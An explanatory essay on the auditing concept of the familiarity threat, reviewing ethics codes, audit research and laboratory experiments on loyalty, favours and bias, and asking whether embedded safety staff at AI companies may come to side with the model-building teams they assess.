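# Familiarity threat: does long closeness to the people being checked soften a reviewer's judgment?

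## What a familiarity threat is

A familiarity threat is the risk that a reviewer becomes too sympathetic to the people being checked, or too trusting of their work, because of a long or close relationship with them. The term comes from the accounting profession's ethics codes, where it describes a danger to auditors, the outside accountants who examine a company's books. Bank examiners, factory inspectors and stock analysts also spend time with the people they judge, and critics have long feared that they will "go native", gradually adopting the outlook and interests of those people.

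AI companies now employ embedded safety staff in a similar position, who assess the risks of the company's models while working every day with the teams that build them. Does the evidence from the older fields predict that these staff will come to side with those teams? Answering that requires defining some terms first, because "familiarity" covers several things that can happen separately, and because much of the evidence uses the vocabulary of auditing.

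### The threat in the accountants' codes

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) defines the familiarity threat in the 2025 edition of its international code of ethics. It is the danger that, through a long or close relationship with a client or an employer, an accountant will be "too sympathetic to their interests or too accepting of their work". A framework from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which took effect in December 2015, uses almost the same words but mentions only clients (AICPA, 2024). By including employers, IESBA extends the idea to people who check an organisation from the inside.

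The definition uses "or" twice, and each one widens its scope. A relationship can be long without being close, and an accountant can accept a client's work too readily without caring about the client's interests. García-Blandón and Argilés-Bosch, in *The interaction effects of firm and partner tenure on audit quality*, quote an earlier, narrower definition from a 2003 draft of the international code, which mentions only a close relationship and only sympathy.

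A threat in this sense is a circumstance, and the AICPA states that an accountant who faces one has not necessarily broken a rule. The accountant has to ask whether a reasonable and well-informed outsider would think the threat serious enough to compromise the work. If so, the accountant must remove the circumstance, apply a safeguard or give up the job. These rules reflect their writers' judgment about what could go wrong and are not evidence of how often it does.

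IESBA lists four threats besides familiarity. The last column shows its examples for accountants who work inside a company, which are closer to the situation of safety staff than its examples for outside auditors.

| Threat | What may bend the judgment | IESBA's example for an employed accountant |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship | Long association with people who influence business decisions |
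| Self-interest | A financial or other interest | Taking part in the employer's incentive pay |
| Self-review | Relying on one's own or a colleague's earlier work | Choosing the accounting treatment for a merger after doing the feasibility study behind it |
| Advocacy | Promoting the organisation's position | Having the chance to manipulate a prospectus to get better financing |
| Intimidation | Actual or perceived pressure | Facing dismissal over a disagreement about an accounting principle |

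The American list has seven entries. Intimidation appears on it as "undue influence". The two additions are management participation, where the reviewer takes over part of management's job, and adverse interest, where reviewer and client are opponents, for example in a lawsuit, and hostility can distort the review.

Familiarity and self-interest threats occur together in practice, though they are easy to separate in principle. An auditor who sells her shares in a client removes one self-interest threat, but her friendship with the finance director remains. In its discussion of long association, IESBA counts both the fear of losing an old client and the wish to keep a close personal relationship with a senior manager as self-interest threats. A reviewer's growing financial interest in keeping the relationship, as distinct from liking or loyalty, is called economic bonding. Because these threats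 occur together, finding that long-serving auditors are lenient doesn't show that familiarity made them so. The Journal of Accountancy names familiarity, self-interest and self-review as the threats that come up most often in claims against auditors, but those claims are plaintiffs' allegations and don't settle the cause either.

### Length, closeness and embedding

People often confuse three facts about a reviewer when they talk about familiarity. Tenure is how long a reviewer, or reviewing firm, has checked the same organisation. Closeness is how well the reviewer knows and likes the people there. Embedding is where the reviewer works, whom they see each day, and whose organisation chart they appear on.

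Each can be high while the others are low. An audit partner who visits a client for a few weeks every winter may reach a seventh year and still barely know the finance director. A new inspector with a desk inside the plant eats lunch with its engineers from the first week. IESBA lists the overall length of the relationship, its personal closeness, and the frequency and extent of contact as separate factors that make a familiarity threat larger or smaller. It also gives the example of an auditor who grows close to a senior manager over some years. When the manager leaves, the threat falls, although the auditor's tenure has not changed.

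The code's closest equivalent to embedding is the loan of staff. An audit firm may lend employees to a company it audits only for a short period, and only if they take on no management responsibilities. IESBA warns that "safeguards are often not available" when such a loan brings the firm too close to management's views and interests. It is less strict about long service alone, for which it suggests several remedies, including a change of role or a review by someone outside the team.

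Tenure still dominates both rules and research, mostly because years are easy to count. IESBA requires a lead partner to leave a listed company's audit after seven years, and lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have set their own limits. There is no public record of how much an auditor likes a client. Studies of tenure therefore measure closeness only to the extent that the two grow together, and they hardly measure embedding at all.

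### Softer judgment, softer reporting and plain complacency

The economist Linda DeAngelo proposed in 1981 a definition of audit quality that much later research has used. As García-Blandón and Argilés-Bosch put it, quality is the joint probability that an auditor will both detect and report a material misstatement, meaning an error in the accounts large enough to matter to a reader. In symbols:

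P(detect and report) = P(detect) × P(report, given detection)

An example with invented numbers shows why the split is important. Suppose an auditor detects 80% of serious errors and reports 90% of those, so 72% of the errors come to light. If familiarity lowers detection to 60% and the auditor still reports 90% of what they detect, 54% come to light. If detection stays at 80% but reporting falls to 67.5%, the result is also 54%. An outsider who sees only the published accounts cannot tell which happened.

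Softer judgment means noticing fewer problems. An auditor looks at an optimistic sales forecast and sincerely finds it reasonable, because the manager who made it has been right before and seems careful. Softer reporting means seeing a problem and either not mentioning it or describing it so mildly that nobody has to act. García-Blandón and Argilés-Bosch use the term "familiarity effect" for softer reporting. In their account, an auditor's ability to detect errors grows with knowledge of the client, while the willingness to report them may shrink. IESBA's phrase "too accepting of their work" covers softer judgment as well. A protected channel for raising concerns can help a reviewer who sees a problem and hesitates to report it, but not one who sincerely believes there is no problem.

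Going native, in the full sense, involves a slow softening of judgment. The auditing theorists Mautz and Sharaf, quoted by García-Blandón and Argilés-Bosch, wrote in 1961 that the greatest danger to an auditor's independence was "a slow, gradual, almost casual erosion" of disinterestedness. Kaplan and Mikes (2012) raise a similar concern in *Managing Risks* about risk experts whom investment banks place among their traders. They favour the arrangement because a bank's risks can change too fast for anyone watching from a distance. But according to a summary on the Management And Accounting Web, they make the chief executive and the senior risk officer responsible for stopping those experts from becoming "deal makers rather than deal questioners".

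Complacency differs from sympathy, though it can produce the same missed errors. A technician who has inspected the same lift forty times may stop looking hard at it, even though no personal relationship is involved. In auditing, Hoyle suggested in 1978 that a long engagement can turn the audit programme into routine, and Shockley in 1981 listed "complacency, lack of innovation, less rigorous audit procedures" alongside a growing confidence in the client. In principle, one way to tell the two apart is to see what happens when the client's staff change but the files stay the same. An auditor who becomes more careful when a new finance director arrives was probably influenced by the relationship with the old one, while an auditor who keeps ticking the same boxes was probably working from habit.

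The codes do not make this distinction clearly. IESBA counts long association with the financial statements themselves as a source of familiarity, alongside long association with managers. Few of the available measures make the distinction either, so a finding that reviewers miss more as the years pass could have either explanation unless the researcher separated them.

### How an audit works and how researchers score one

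Each year a company's managers prepare accounts that show what it earned, owns and owes. An outside audit firm, which the company pays, examines them and gives an opinion on whether they are free of material misstatement. The auditors cannot recheck every transaction, so they work out where serious errors are most likely and test samples. They also confirm balances with banks, watch the company count its stock, and press managers to defend their estimates. When they find an error, they ask the managers to correct it. If the managers refuse, the auditors can qualify their opinion or resign. Most of the argument between auditors and managers happens in private before publication, and readers see only the resulting accounts.

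The audit partner, usually one of the firm's owners, leads the work, settles disputed points with the client's executives, and bears responsibility for the opinion, while junior staff come and go. The length of the relationship with a client can therefore be measured separately for the firm and for the partner. García-Blandón and Argilés-Bosch point out that a partner's first year with a client that is new to the firm differs from a first year with one the firm has audited for twenty years. In the second case, colleagues and files already hold much of what the partner needs to know, and those colleagues may also have old loyalties to the client.

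Outsiders can't watch an audit, so researchers look for signs of whether it was good or bad. The most direct sign is a restatement, a company's official correction of accounts it has already published. A restatement shows that the auditor either missed a misstatement or let it pass, but it captures only errors that someone later caught. Researchers also look at going-concern warnings, in which an auditor expresses written doubt that the company will survive the coming year. No client wants such a warning, so it is a fair test of whether an auditor is willing to displease a client.

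The measure that researchers use most is less direct. Profit and cash differ, because accountants record a sale when the company makes it and not when the customer pays, and because they set aside sums for debts that may go bad. These differences are accruals:

total accruals = profit − cash from operations

Many accruals are routine, but others rest on managers' estimates, and a manager who wants a better year can estimate generously. Researchers use a statistical model to predict the accruals that a company of a given size and growth would normally have, and call the remainder discretionary accruals. If a company reports a profit of 100 million and took in 70 million of cash, its accruals are 30 million. If the model predicts 22 million, the other 8 million are discretionary. A large discretionary figure suggests that managers estimated too generously and the auditor accepted it. The measure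 is rough, because a company may have honest reasons for unusual accruals and the result depends on the model. García-Blandón and Argilés-Bosch, who used the measure on listed Spanish companies, report that some of their results changed with the method of estimating accruals.

A last difficulty, reverse causation, affects nearly every study that compares long and short tenures. Here it means that poor reporting shortens a reviewer's tenure, rather than tenure affecting the quality of reporting. For example, 100 companies with clean books and 100 with messy ones might each hire a new auditor. At the messy companies, managers dismiss auditors who object and other auditors resign before a scandal reaches them, so most of these relationships end within a few years. A researcher who arrives in the tenth year finds that nearly all the long-serving auditors have clean clients, and may conclude that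 long service improves audits, even though no auditor got better. This sorting could even hide a real decline if auditors grew softer but the worst clients had already left the long-tenure group.

### Safety staff inside AI companies

Embedded safety staff test whether a new model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. They try to bypass its safeguards, look for signs that it deceives its users, and write assessments that executives can read before deciding whether to release it. Some also build the safeguards that they or their colleagues later test, which adds what accountants call a self-review threat to the familiarity threat.

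Companies in other industries often describe such roles using the three lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). The first line is the teams that make the product and take the risks. The second is specialists who monitor those risks and challenge the first line. The third is internal audit, which is independent of management and reports to the board. Embedded safety staff mostly belong in the second line, but they also do first-line work when they build as well as test.

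In its previous paper on the Three Lines Model, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) wrote that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. Second-line work therefore involves some closeness to management, and under the model, independent assurance has to come from the third line. The IIA replaced that paper in July 2026, but Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, reports that the core structure remains.

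Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found that checks at leading AI developers at the end of 2025 covered mainly narrow technical matters, such as outside tests of particular model capabilities and security certificates. They saw little evidence that anyone gave assurance on governance and organisational controls as a whole. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks the companies that sign it to assign responsibility for assurance of their risk processes and to report the results to the board or its equivalent, but it lets them decide who does the work.

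The work also follows a different schedule from an audit. Gomez and colleagues put major model releases at roughly one every 110 days, whereas a company's accounts follow a yearly cycle. Between releases, safety staff share projects and meetings with the builders, and many also share equity and a sense of mission with them. Three months into the job, a safety researcher may have spent more hours with the people under review than a visiting audit partner does in several years. But audit researchers most often measure familiarity by tenure, which would make that safety researcher a newcomer.

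## Why closeness could weaken or improve a reviewer's judgment

Whether three months of daily contact could soften a safety researcher's judgment depends on how closeness affects reviewers. If they side with the people they eat lunch with, the risk starts in the first weeks. If they grow lenient because a client has become profitable, or because they have already approved the same doubtful practice several times, it takes longer. Psychologists and economists have described six mechanisms by which closeness could weaken judgment, and each should leave different evidence. Closeness could also improve judgment, since a reviewer who knows an organisation well can find problems that a newcomer would miss.

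### Belonging, owing and habit

Social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s and 1980s, holds that people draw part of their sense of self from the groups they belong to. In "minimal group" experiments, even strangers sorted into groups on a trivial basis favoured their own group. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, apply the idea to auditors. An auditor who works beside a client's staff starts to think of them as "us" and then interprets unclear evidence as they would. If this sense of belonging makes auditors lenient, they should be lenient towards everyone at the client, including a finance director who arrived last week. The effect should be weaker in auditors who think of themselves first as members of their profession.

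Reciprocity is an obligation to particular people. The sociologist Alvin Gouldner argued in 1960 that nearly all societies expect people to help, and not harm, those who have helped them. Suppose a manager stays late to answer an auditor's questions, or finds the auditor's daughter an internship. Pressing that manager over an estimate now feels ungrateful, even though the auditor never decides to return the favor with a softer report. Moore and colleagues point to medicine, where studies find that meals, travel and free samples from drug companies influence doctors, who strenuously deny it. Such a sense of obligation can arise from one generous act in the first week, and it should end when the giver leaves.

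Habituation can weaken a reviewer's judgment even when she feels no goodwill toward the people she checks. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people who start an estimate from a given number tend to adjust too little away from it. An auditor who opens last year's file has such a number in front of her. She looks for what has changed since then, so she may never notice an error that has been in the accounts from the beginning. In *Audit Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery*, Singer and Zhang list this kind of complacency separately from economic and social bonds.

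Whether the missed errors raise or lower the client's reported profit should help to distinguish habit from sympathy. An auditor dulled by habit should overlook errors that understate profit as easily as errors that inflate it, while a sympathetic auditor should mostly overlook errors that suit the client. An auditor who identifies with the whole company stays lenient after its finance director leaves, so a change of director would not distinguish the two causes, but this comparison still would.

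### Money and side deals

The classic account of economic bonding is from a 1981 paper by Linda DeAngelo, not the one in which she defined audit quality. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, set out the steps. An auditor learns a client's systems in the first year, so later audits cost less. Firms bidding for a new client know this, and competition pushes the first-year fee below cost, which accountants call low-balling. The winner recovers the loss in later years by charging more than the work costs.

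In a made-up example, a firm charges 70 for a first audit that costs it 100. Each later audit costs 80 and the firm charges 90, so it needs three of them to recover the first-year loss of 30, ignoring interest. If the client leaves after the second year, the firm is still 20 short, so the client's managers can use the threat of leaving in an argument over the accounts.

The pressure can start as soon as the firm has made its investment, because it then has something to lose. It grows with tenure only if the value of keeping the client grows, and *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) did find that fees rose and hours fell over American partners' five-year terms.

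DeAngelo also argued that a firm's other clients give it a reason to stay independent, since it risks losing them if it is found to have indulged one client. Its income from them acts as a "collateral bond", so larger firms should be more independent. Simunic and Stein called her argument "essentially mechanistic" and pointed out that nobody had yet demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing. In Lee and Gu's model in *Low balling, legal liability and auditor independence* (1998), low first-year fees are part of an efficient arrangement when auditors also face legal liability. The effect of future income on independence depends largely on who can take that income away. It gives auditors a reason to please whoever really chooses them, whether managers or shareholders.

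Some of the evidence also fits poorly with the simplest version of bonding, which predicts that auditors will be softest on their largest clients. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) reports that, among potentially distressed companies, larger clients were more likely to receive a going-concern warning, and explains this as auditors protecting their reputations. Moore and colleagues would reply that a partner's interests differ from the firm's, since a partner's career may depend on a single account that the firm could lose without much harm. Either way, leniency that comes from bonding should increase with the value of renewal and disappear when renewal is impossible, as in the last year before a compulsory change of firm.

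In an experiment with 73 audit partners from four of the five largest firms, *Contingent economic rents* found that the prospect of future income from a client led partners to read the evidence favourably before they had reached a decision. This suggests that money can affect how auditors interpret evidence, not only what they are willing to report.

Collusion is more deliberate. The economist Jean Tirole modelled it in 1986 with an owner, a supervisor and an agent whose work the supervisor checks. The owner cannot see how productive the agent is, but the supervisor sometimes obtains evidence and can hide it but not forge it. If hiding it is worth 50 to the agent, the agent can offer the supervisor up to 50 to do so, and an owner who wants the truth must make reporting worth more than that. The offer might be a future job. No court would enforce such a bargain, so the supervisor and agent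 have to trust each other, which is easier after years of dealing together.

*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a deal made before the supervisor has found anything, in which the agent pays the supervisor not to monitor. The supervisor then never learns the truth, instead of learning it and hiding it. Both kinds of collusion are deliberate and benefit both parties, so a large enough reward for honest reporting should break them.

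### Drift without a decision

Moore and colleagues think deliberate corruption is the exception among auditors and unconscious bias far more common. They use the term "moral seduction" for a gradual build-up of pressures that professionals don't notice. They imagine an auditor over four years to explain how Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that collapsed in the Enron scandal, could have approved Enron's accounts. In the first year, she accepts a practice that the rules barely allow. In the second, the client slightly breaks the rules, and she ignores it because objecting would cast doubt on her earlier decision. In the third, she endorses a clear violation and hopes the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, she and the client are working together to cover up the violations.

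They offer this as a hypothesis about Andersen. By the third year, the auditor in the story clearly knows that something is wrong, so unconscious bias explains the start of the story better than the end. To explain the start, they draw on research into how people handle evidence when they have a stake in the answer. People scrutinize unwelcome facts more closely and accept welcome ones quickly. They are also more willing to approve someone else's slanted proposal than to make one themselves, and an auditor's job is to decide whether to approve accounts that managers wrote. The bias gets worse when auditors have to answer to clients and superiors whose views they already know, because they start looking for reasons to agree.

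If drift softens an auditor's judgment, her own past approvals should affect it more than her friendships or length of service do. Of two auditors with equal tenure, only the one who accepted last year's borderline practice should defend this year's version of it. Auditors who drift would also be likely to approve a gradual change that they would reject if it happened all at once. An auditor who missed an error through habit can correct it when a colleague points it out, but one who has drifted will probably argue.

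Drift also differs from collusion in that it changes the auditor's private opinion along with her public report, whereas a colluding auditor's private opinion stays accurate. Rewards for honesty do little against drift, because the auditor already thinks she is being honest. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found in the laboratory that private judgments shifted even when participants had clear incentives to be objective.

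### What a reviewer learns

A large company may have subsidiaries in dozens of countries and its own way of recording each type of sale. A new auditor has to work out which computer systems feed which accounts, and which employees understand them. By her fourth audit, she may know the warehouse where the stock count usually goes wrong and the manager whose forecasts have been too high three years running. She can then spend less time on settled matters and more where errors are likely. Closeness to the staff also helps, since they may mention to someone they know a worry they would never email to a stranger.

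Knowledge may also make a reviewer more willing to report problems. It is hard to talk an auditor out of an objection when she understands the contract as well as the finance director does. A newcomer may drop the same objection because she isn't sure she understands the contract, and an outsider might mistake her uncertainty for leniency.

Some evidence on working hours fits this account. Gipper and colleagues found that audits of American companies took the most hours in a new partner's first year and fewer each year after that. Hours fell more steeply under inexperienced partners, who presumably had more to learn. At large clients, the extra partner hours came in the year before a handover, apparently because the incoming partner was already shadowing the outgoing one.

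An auditor may work fewer hours on a familiar client because they have learned about it or because they have stopped checking carefully. In a 2010 study of planned hours, Bedard and Johnstone cautioned that they could not separate learning from "decreased skepticism" without a measure of audit quality. The large audit firms told American regulators in 2003 that knowledge of the client and a stable team can improve audits. This is plausible, but the firms also had a commercial interest in keeping their clients.

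Researchers disagree about what the older studies showed. Moore and colleagues, who argue for moral seduction, cite a 1988 article by Beck, Frecka and Solomon as evidence that audit decisions deteriorate as a relationship lengthens. Gipper and colleagues cite the same article to support the view that knowledge of a client can improve audit quality. Moore and colleagues also cite two other works as evidence of deterioration, but one of them, a 1961 book by Mautz and Sharaf, is a work of theory.

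If learning about the client drives the results, audits should improve quickly in the early years and then level off, with larger gains at complicated clients. They should get worse for a while after the client merges with another company or replaces its accounting system, because the auditor's old knowledge becomes less useful. If habit has dulled the auditor's attention, audits should instead improve after such a change, because the auditor can no longer rely on last year's answers.

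In practice, learning about a client cannot be separated from the mechanisms that weaken a reviewer's judgment. DeAngelo argues that this learning produces the savings that make an old client profitable, so it also gives the auditor's firm a financial reason to keep the client. Friendships and past approvals accumulate over the same years.

### How learning and softening can cancel out

Closeness can improve one part of a reviewer's judgment while weakening another, so it helps to track the parts separately. DeAngelo's definition of audit quality, one of the two most cited according to Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng's *Measuring audit quality*, separates the chance of finding a real problem (d) from the chance of reporting it once found (r). The share of real problems reported is d × r.

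The figures below are invented. They are for one reviewer who learns fast at first and becomes steadily less willing to report problems. Each year has 400 real problems of equal importance.

| Year | d | r | Found | Reported | Found but kept back | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 200 | 190 | 10 | 0.475 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 300 | 255 | 45 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 320 | 192 | 128 | 0.48 |

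The reviewer reports almost the same number of problems in year 1 as in year 10, 190 against 192. In year 1 the reviewer misses half the problems but reports nearly all the others. In year 10 the reviewer finds four problems in five but withholds 128 of those, compared with 10 in year 1. Year 4 is the best of the three because the reviewer has done most of the learning by then, and most of the softening is still to come.

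A flat result in tenure data therefore can't rule out softening. It can't support softening either, because a reviewer who stayed at 0.50 and 0.95 for ten years would produce the same result. More precise statistics don't solve this problem. Gipper and colleagues found no decline in most of their measures of audit quality over a partner's five years, and their tests could have detected a yearly change in discretionary accruals as small as 0.09% of a company's total assets. That is strong evidence about the combined outcome over five years, but we can infer little from it about d or r alone.

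Anyone choosing a remedy needs to know more than the combined outcome, though that may be enough for an investor who cares only how many errors come to light. Training would help the reviewer in year 1, but by year 10 the reviewer needs protection from the client or a replacement, who would start again at 0.50. Year 10 could also be worse than it looks, because the model leaves out the possibility that the problems a reviewer doesn't report are the most serious ones, and that managers who expect silence create more problems.

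### Measuring d and r separately

Published reports show only what reviewers chose to disclose, so researchers first need an independent count of the problems that existed. They can get one from a second inspection. In the US, federal inspectors revisit nursing homes that state inspectors have recently checked, and compare the two lists of problems. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2008 that in about 70% of these repeat inspections, the state team had missed at least one problem at the lowest level of non-compliance. In nine states, at least a quarter of the repeat inspections found a serious problem that the state team had missed, while in seven states none did.

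The comparison only partly separates d from r. A state inspector who records a problem but rates it too mildly must have seen it, but when the problem is missing from the report, nobody can tell whether the inspector overlooked it or chose to leave it out.

A forced change of reviewer can also expose hidden problems. After Andersen collapsed, its clients had to hire new auditors, and journalists and short sellers were also scrutinizing those companies closely. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) compared how often earlier frauds then came to light at these companies and at others. In a made-up example, 3% of the former Andersen clients are found to have committed fraud, compared with 1% of other companies. If fraud had been equally common in both groups, ordinary scrutiny catches at most a third of it. A third is also the paper's best estimate from the real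 data. The comparison doesn't show whether the earlier auditors missed the frauds or noticed them and said nothing.

Other designs also can't separate failing to notice a problem from failing to report it. *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989) compared detection rates between inspectors, using more than a thousand inspections and a statistical model that allows for missed violations. An inspector with a low rate might overlook violations or be reluctant to write them down. Singer and Zhang measured how long misstatements lasted, counting the auditor's tenure only up to the year the misstatement began so that the misstatement itself couldn't shorten the measured tenure. But an error can last because the auditor was slow to notice it or slow to report it.

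These studies don't record what the reviewer privately noticed. Researchers could plant known errors in a set of files and ask reviewers to log every concern confidentially before they talk to the client. The share of planted errors that a reviewer logs would be d, and the share of those logged errors that appear in the final report would be r. A fixed rota should decide who reviews which client, so that bad results cannot affect who stays. The log would have to remain confidential, and a colluding reviewer would still leave out the worst errors, which would make a low r look like a low d.

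Even a reviewer who keeps the log honestly would miss some drift. Once an aggressive estimate seems normal, the reviewer won't log it. The drift then lowers d, but learning may raise d and hide the drop. The invented reviewer's d of 0.80 in year 10 might have been 0.90 with the same knowledge and no loyalty. To find out, a researcher would have to give the same files to someone who knows the company equally well but has no history with its people. Such reviewers are rare, because most people get to know a company that well by working with its people.

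## Laboratory experiments on group loyalty, favours and self-serving judgment

Loyalty is easier to separate from knowledge in a laboratory. An experimenter gives strangers the same information, ties some of them to one person and some to another, and compares their decisions. Poor results can't shorten anyone's tenure, so reverse causation is not a problem. However, the ties are usually only minutes old, and most participants are students with no career at stake.

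### Groups invented for an afternoon

Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971), in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, tested how little it takes for people to favour their own group. They sorted schoolboys aged 14 and 15 into two groups on a pretext, such as whether a boy had guessed too many or too few dots on a screen. Each boy then divided money between pairs of other boys, identified only by code number and group, and could not give any to himself. According to FORRT's *Minimal Group Effect*, a chapter from a network that teaches reproducible research methods, the design aimed to remove earlier contact, conflict and self-interest, leaving only the group label.

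The boys favoured their own group. One set of options ranged from 7 points for a boy's own group and 1 for the other group to 19 for his own and 25 for the other. The last option gave his group the most points, but many boys chose a smaller amount that kept their group ahead. By the mid-1980s, more than 20 experiments with variants of this procedure had supported the basic finding.

People's preference for their own group is modest, at least when researchers measure it by cooperation. Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014), in *In-group favoritism in cooperation*, pooled experiments in which people had to give something up to help others. They found a "small to medium" preference for members of one's own group, which by the usual convention means between 0.2 and 0.5 of a standard deviation. At 0.3, about 62% of people dealing with their own group would cooperate more than the average person dealing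 with outsiders. With no preference, the figure would be 50%.

They also found that favouritism was stronger when both people knew they belonged to the same group than when only one of them did. Belonging alone doesn't easily explain this difference, because people who care more about their own group should do so whether or not the other person knows they share it. The difference makes more sense if people help their own group because they expect help in return. Later experiments also suggest this, so some of what looks like loyalty may be an expectation of future favours.

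The larger problem with applying the minimal-group experiments to reviewers is that dividing money is different from judging work. A boy can give his own group more points without misjudging how many there are. The experiments show that partiality can start within minutes and without friendship, but they don't show that it changes what people notice.

### A soft drink and two tokens

The best-known experiment on favours is Dennis Regan's, from 1971. A student secretly working for Regan left the room during a session and came back with a soft drink for the participant, who hadn't asked for one. Later the student asked the participant to buy raffle tickets. Participants who had received the drink bought about twice as many tickets as those who had not. The favour increased purchases even among participants who did not much like the student.

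Few studies have closely repeated Regan's experiment. In a related test, *The Effect of a Favor on Public and Private Compliance*, Whatley, Webster and colleagues (1999) studied 166 students, some of whom received a small favour before a request, to separate the wish to look grateful from a private sense of obligation. Later researchers cite the result as evidence that people have partly internalised the rule of returning favours. However, buying a raffle ticket, as Regan's participants did, costs only the buyer, whereas a reviewer who returns a favour with a lenient report harms someone else.

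In *You Owe Me*, the economists Malmendier and Schmidt (2017) included that third person in their experiment. A "decision maker", paid a fixed 20 tokens a round, chose between two sellers' products on behalf of a client. Each product was a simple lottery, so everyone could see what it was likely to pay the client. Before the products appeared, one of the sellers could give up a token so that the decision maker received two. Everyone was anonymous and met new partners each round, and neither the sellers nor the client found out which product the decision maker had picked. A seller therefore could not reward a favourable choice afterwards, which rules out economic bonding and collusion.

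When no gifts were possible, decision makers chose the product their client preferred in 92% of cases. In the 2012 working version of the paper, Malmendier and Schmidt report that a gift doubled the giver's chance of being chosen, from 34% to 68%. In some rounds the giver's product was plainly worse, for example paying the client 10 or 14 points when the rival product paid 17 or 19. Decision makers who had received a gift still chose the worse product about half the time in such rounds. Those 480 choices came from only 24 decision makers, but the published version had more participants, 740 students in all, according to the American Economic Association's article *You owe me* (2017). The published version's appendix reports an average gift effect of 29 percentage points.

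Decision makers also punished sellers who could have given a gift and didn't. When such a seller had the better product, fewer than 60% of decision makers bought it, compared with more than 90% when gifts were impossible. If a reviewer is used to small kindnesses from most teams, a team that offers none could get a harsher review for no good reason. Familiarity would then distort comparisons between teams even if the reviewer's average severity stayed the same.

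The two-token gift had limited influence. Decision makers who bought for themselves almost never took the much worse product, with or without a gift, so they were more generous with a client's money than with their own. In a small set of extra rounds in the published version, the gift no longer helped when the giver's product was worth 16 points less to the client. The effect may therefore be greatest when a reviewer can regard the loss as tolerable. Pan and Xiao's *It's not just the thought that counts* offers some separate support for the main finding. In their experiment, people who received a gift favoured the giver over someone who had only intended to give one.

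Decision makers knew how often they had picked what the client wanted. Their average estimate afterwards was 64.0%, and the true figure was 63.9%. Almost all of them thought the giver had been trying to influence them. In the detection and reporting formula, the gift lowered reporting (r) but did not change detection (d), because people saw which product was better and recommended the other one. This is good evidence that a trivial favour can soften reporting, but it is no evidence that a favour softens judgment.

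Malmendier and Schmidt also tested some remedies. Telling the client about the gift and the choice made little difference. Tripling the gift weakened its effect, possibly because decision makers took a generous gift for granted. Offering decision makers a share of the client's profit reduced favouritism, but clients did so only 30% of the time. When clients could have offered a share and didn't, decision makers favoured the giver even more. None of these decision makers faced a professional body, a court or an angry client, any of which might have stopped them. But favours also occur where reputations are at stake, as when executives do them for the stock analysts who rate their companies.

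### Liking through repeated contact

People can come to like one another without any favours. The psychologist Robert Zajonc reported in 1968 that people rate words, symbols and photographed faces more favourably the more often they have seen them. In 1992 Richard Moreland and Scott Beach tested this with live people by having four women attend 0, 5, 10 or 15 sessions of a university course without talking to anyone. At the end, the more sessions a woman had attended, the more the students liked her.

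In a 2017 meta-analysis, Montoya, Horton and colleagues found that liking rises over the first exposures, levels off and then declines. If the same curve held for colleagues, most of the extra liking would come early, and a reviewer might like a client no more in the tenth year than in the second. It is far from certain that it does hold, because most of the pooled experiments showed people pictures, words or sounds in a single sitting. Colleagues, unlike pictures, also do things that make them more or less likeable.

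In *Behavioral effects of interpersonal attraction* (1971), an experiment with 60 women students, participants were more willing to do what a likeable person asked, but only when the request was fairly large. In this experiment and in Regan's, participants decided whether to do someone a favour and did not have to assess whether that person was right. It is plausible that contact leads to liking and that liking leads to leniency, but these experiments don't test the whole sequence. Repeated exposure is therefore a weak basis for predicting that reviewers will become lenient.

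### Taking a side and then trying to be fair

Moore and colleagues tested whether people who have taken a side can still give an honest private opinion. One experiment used working auditors, but the other two used members of the public and were designed to separate the effects of money from those of personal ties. Each of these had 112 participants, in groups made up of a buyer, a seller, and an agent for each. All four read the same report on a company that settled disputes online. The buyer and seller each publicly stated what they thought the company was worth, and their agents endorsed those figures or suggested changes.

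The agents then gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value, which their principals never saw. They were instructed to be as impartial as they could. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and an agent whose estimate fell within $3 million of that earned an extra $3, so agents could only lose money by slanting their private estimates.

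The agents' private valuations still favoured their own side. In the first experiment, sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. In the second, the averages were $16.5 million and $11.3 million. Both gaps are larger than one standard deviation of the estimates, which is far bigger than the typical preference for one's own group in cooperation experiments. The second experiment also replicated the first, although the same researchers ran both.

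Some agents received a flat $9, others a share of their principal's gains, and others a small fee plus whatever "future business" the principal chose to award. The flat-fee agents had nothing to gain from either side but were still biased, and private bias did not differ significantly between the three groups. Pay did affect what agents said in public. Only 17% of those hoping for future business endorsed their principal's figure as it stood, compared with about half of the others. Most of the changes this group suggested were for the principal to ask for even more.

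Agents knew that their role had affected their estimates, but they underestimated how much. In the second experiment, sellers' agents thought it had raised their estimates by about $1.1 million, but those estimates averaged $2.4 million above the professors'. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by $0.6 million, but they averaged $2.6 million below the professors'. The agents were also overconfident. When they were offered a bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the professors', 57% took it, but only 25% of the estimates were that close. Unlike the Munich decision makers, who could have corrected their choices if they had wanted to, these agents tried to be accurate and failed.

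The second experiment also varied how close the agents were to their principals. Some never met them, some sat beside them and only exchanged paperwork, and some first talked with them for a few minutes about home towns and hobbies. Moore and colleagues expected the last group to be the most biased, but found no significant difference between the groups, even though taking a side did affect the agents' judgment. On its face, this counts against the familiarity threat.

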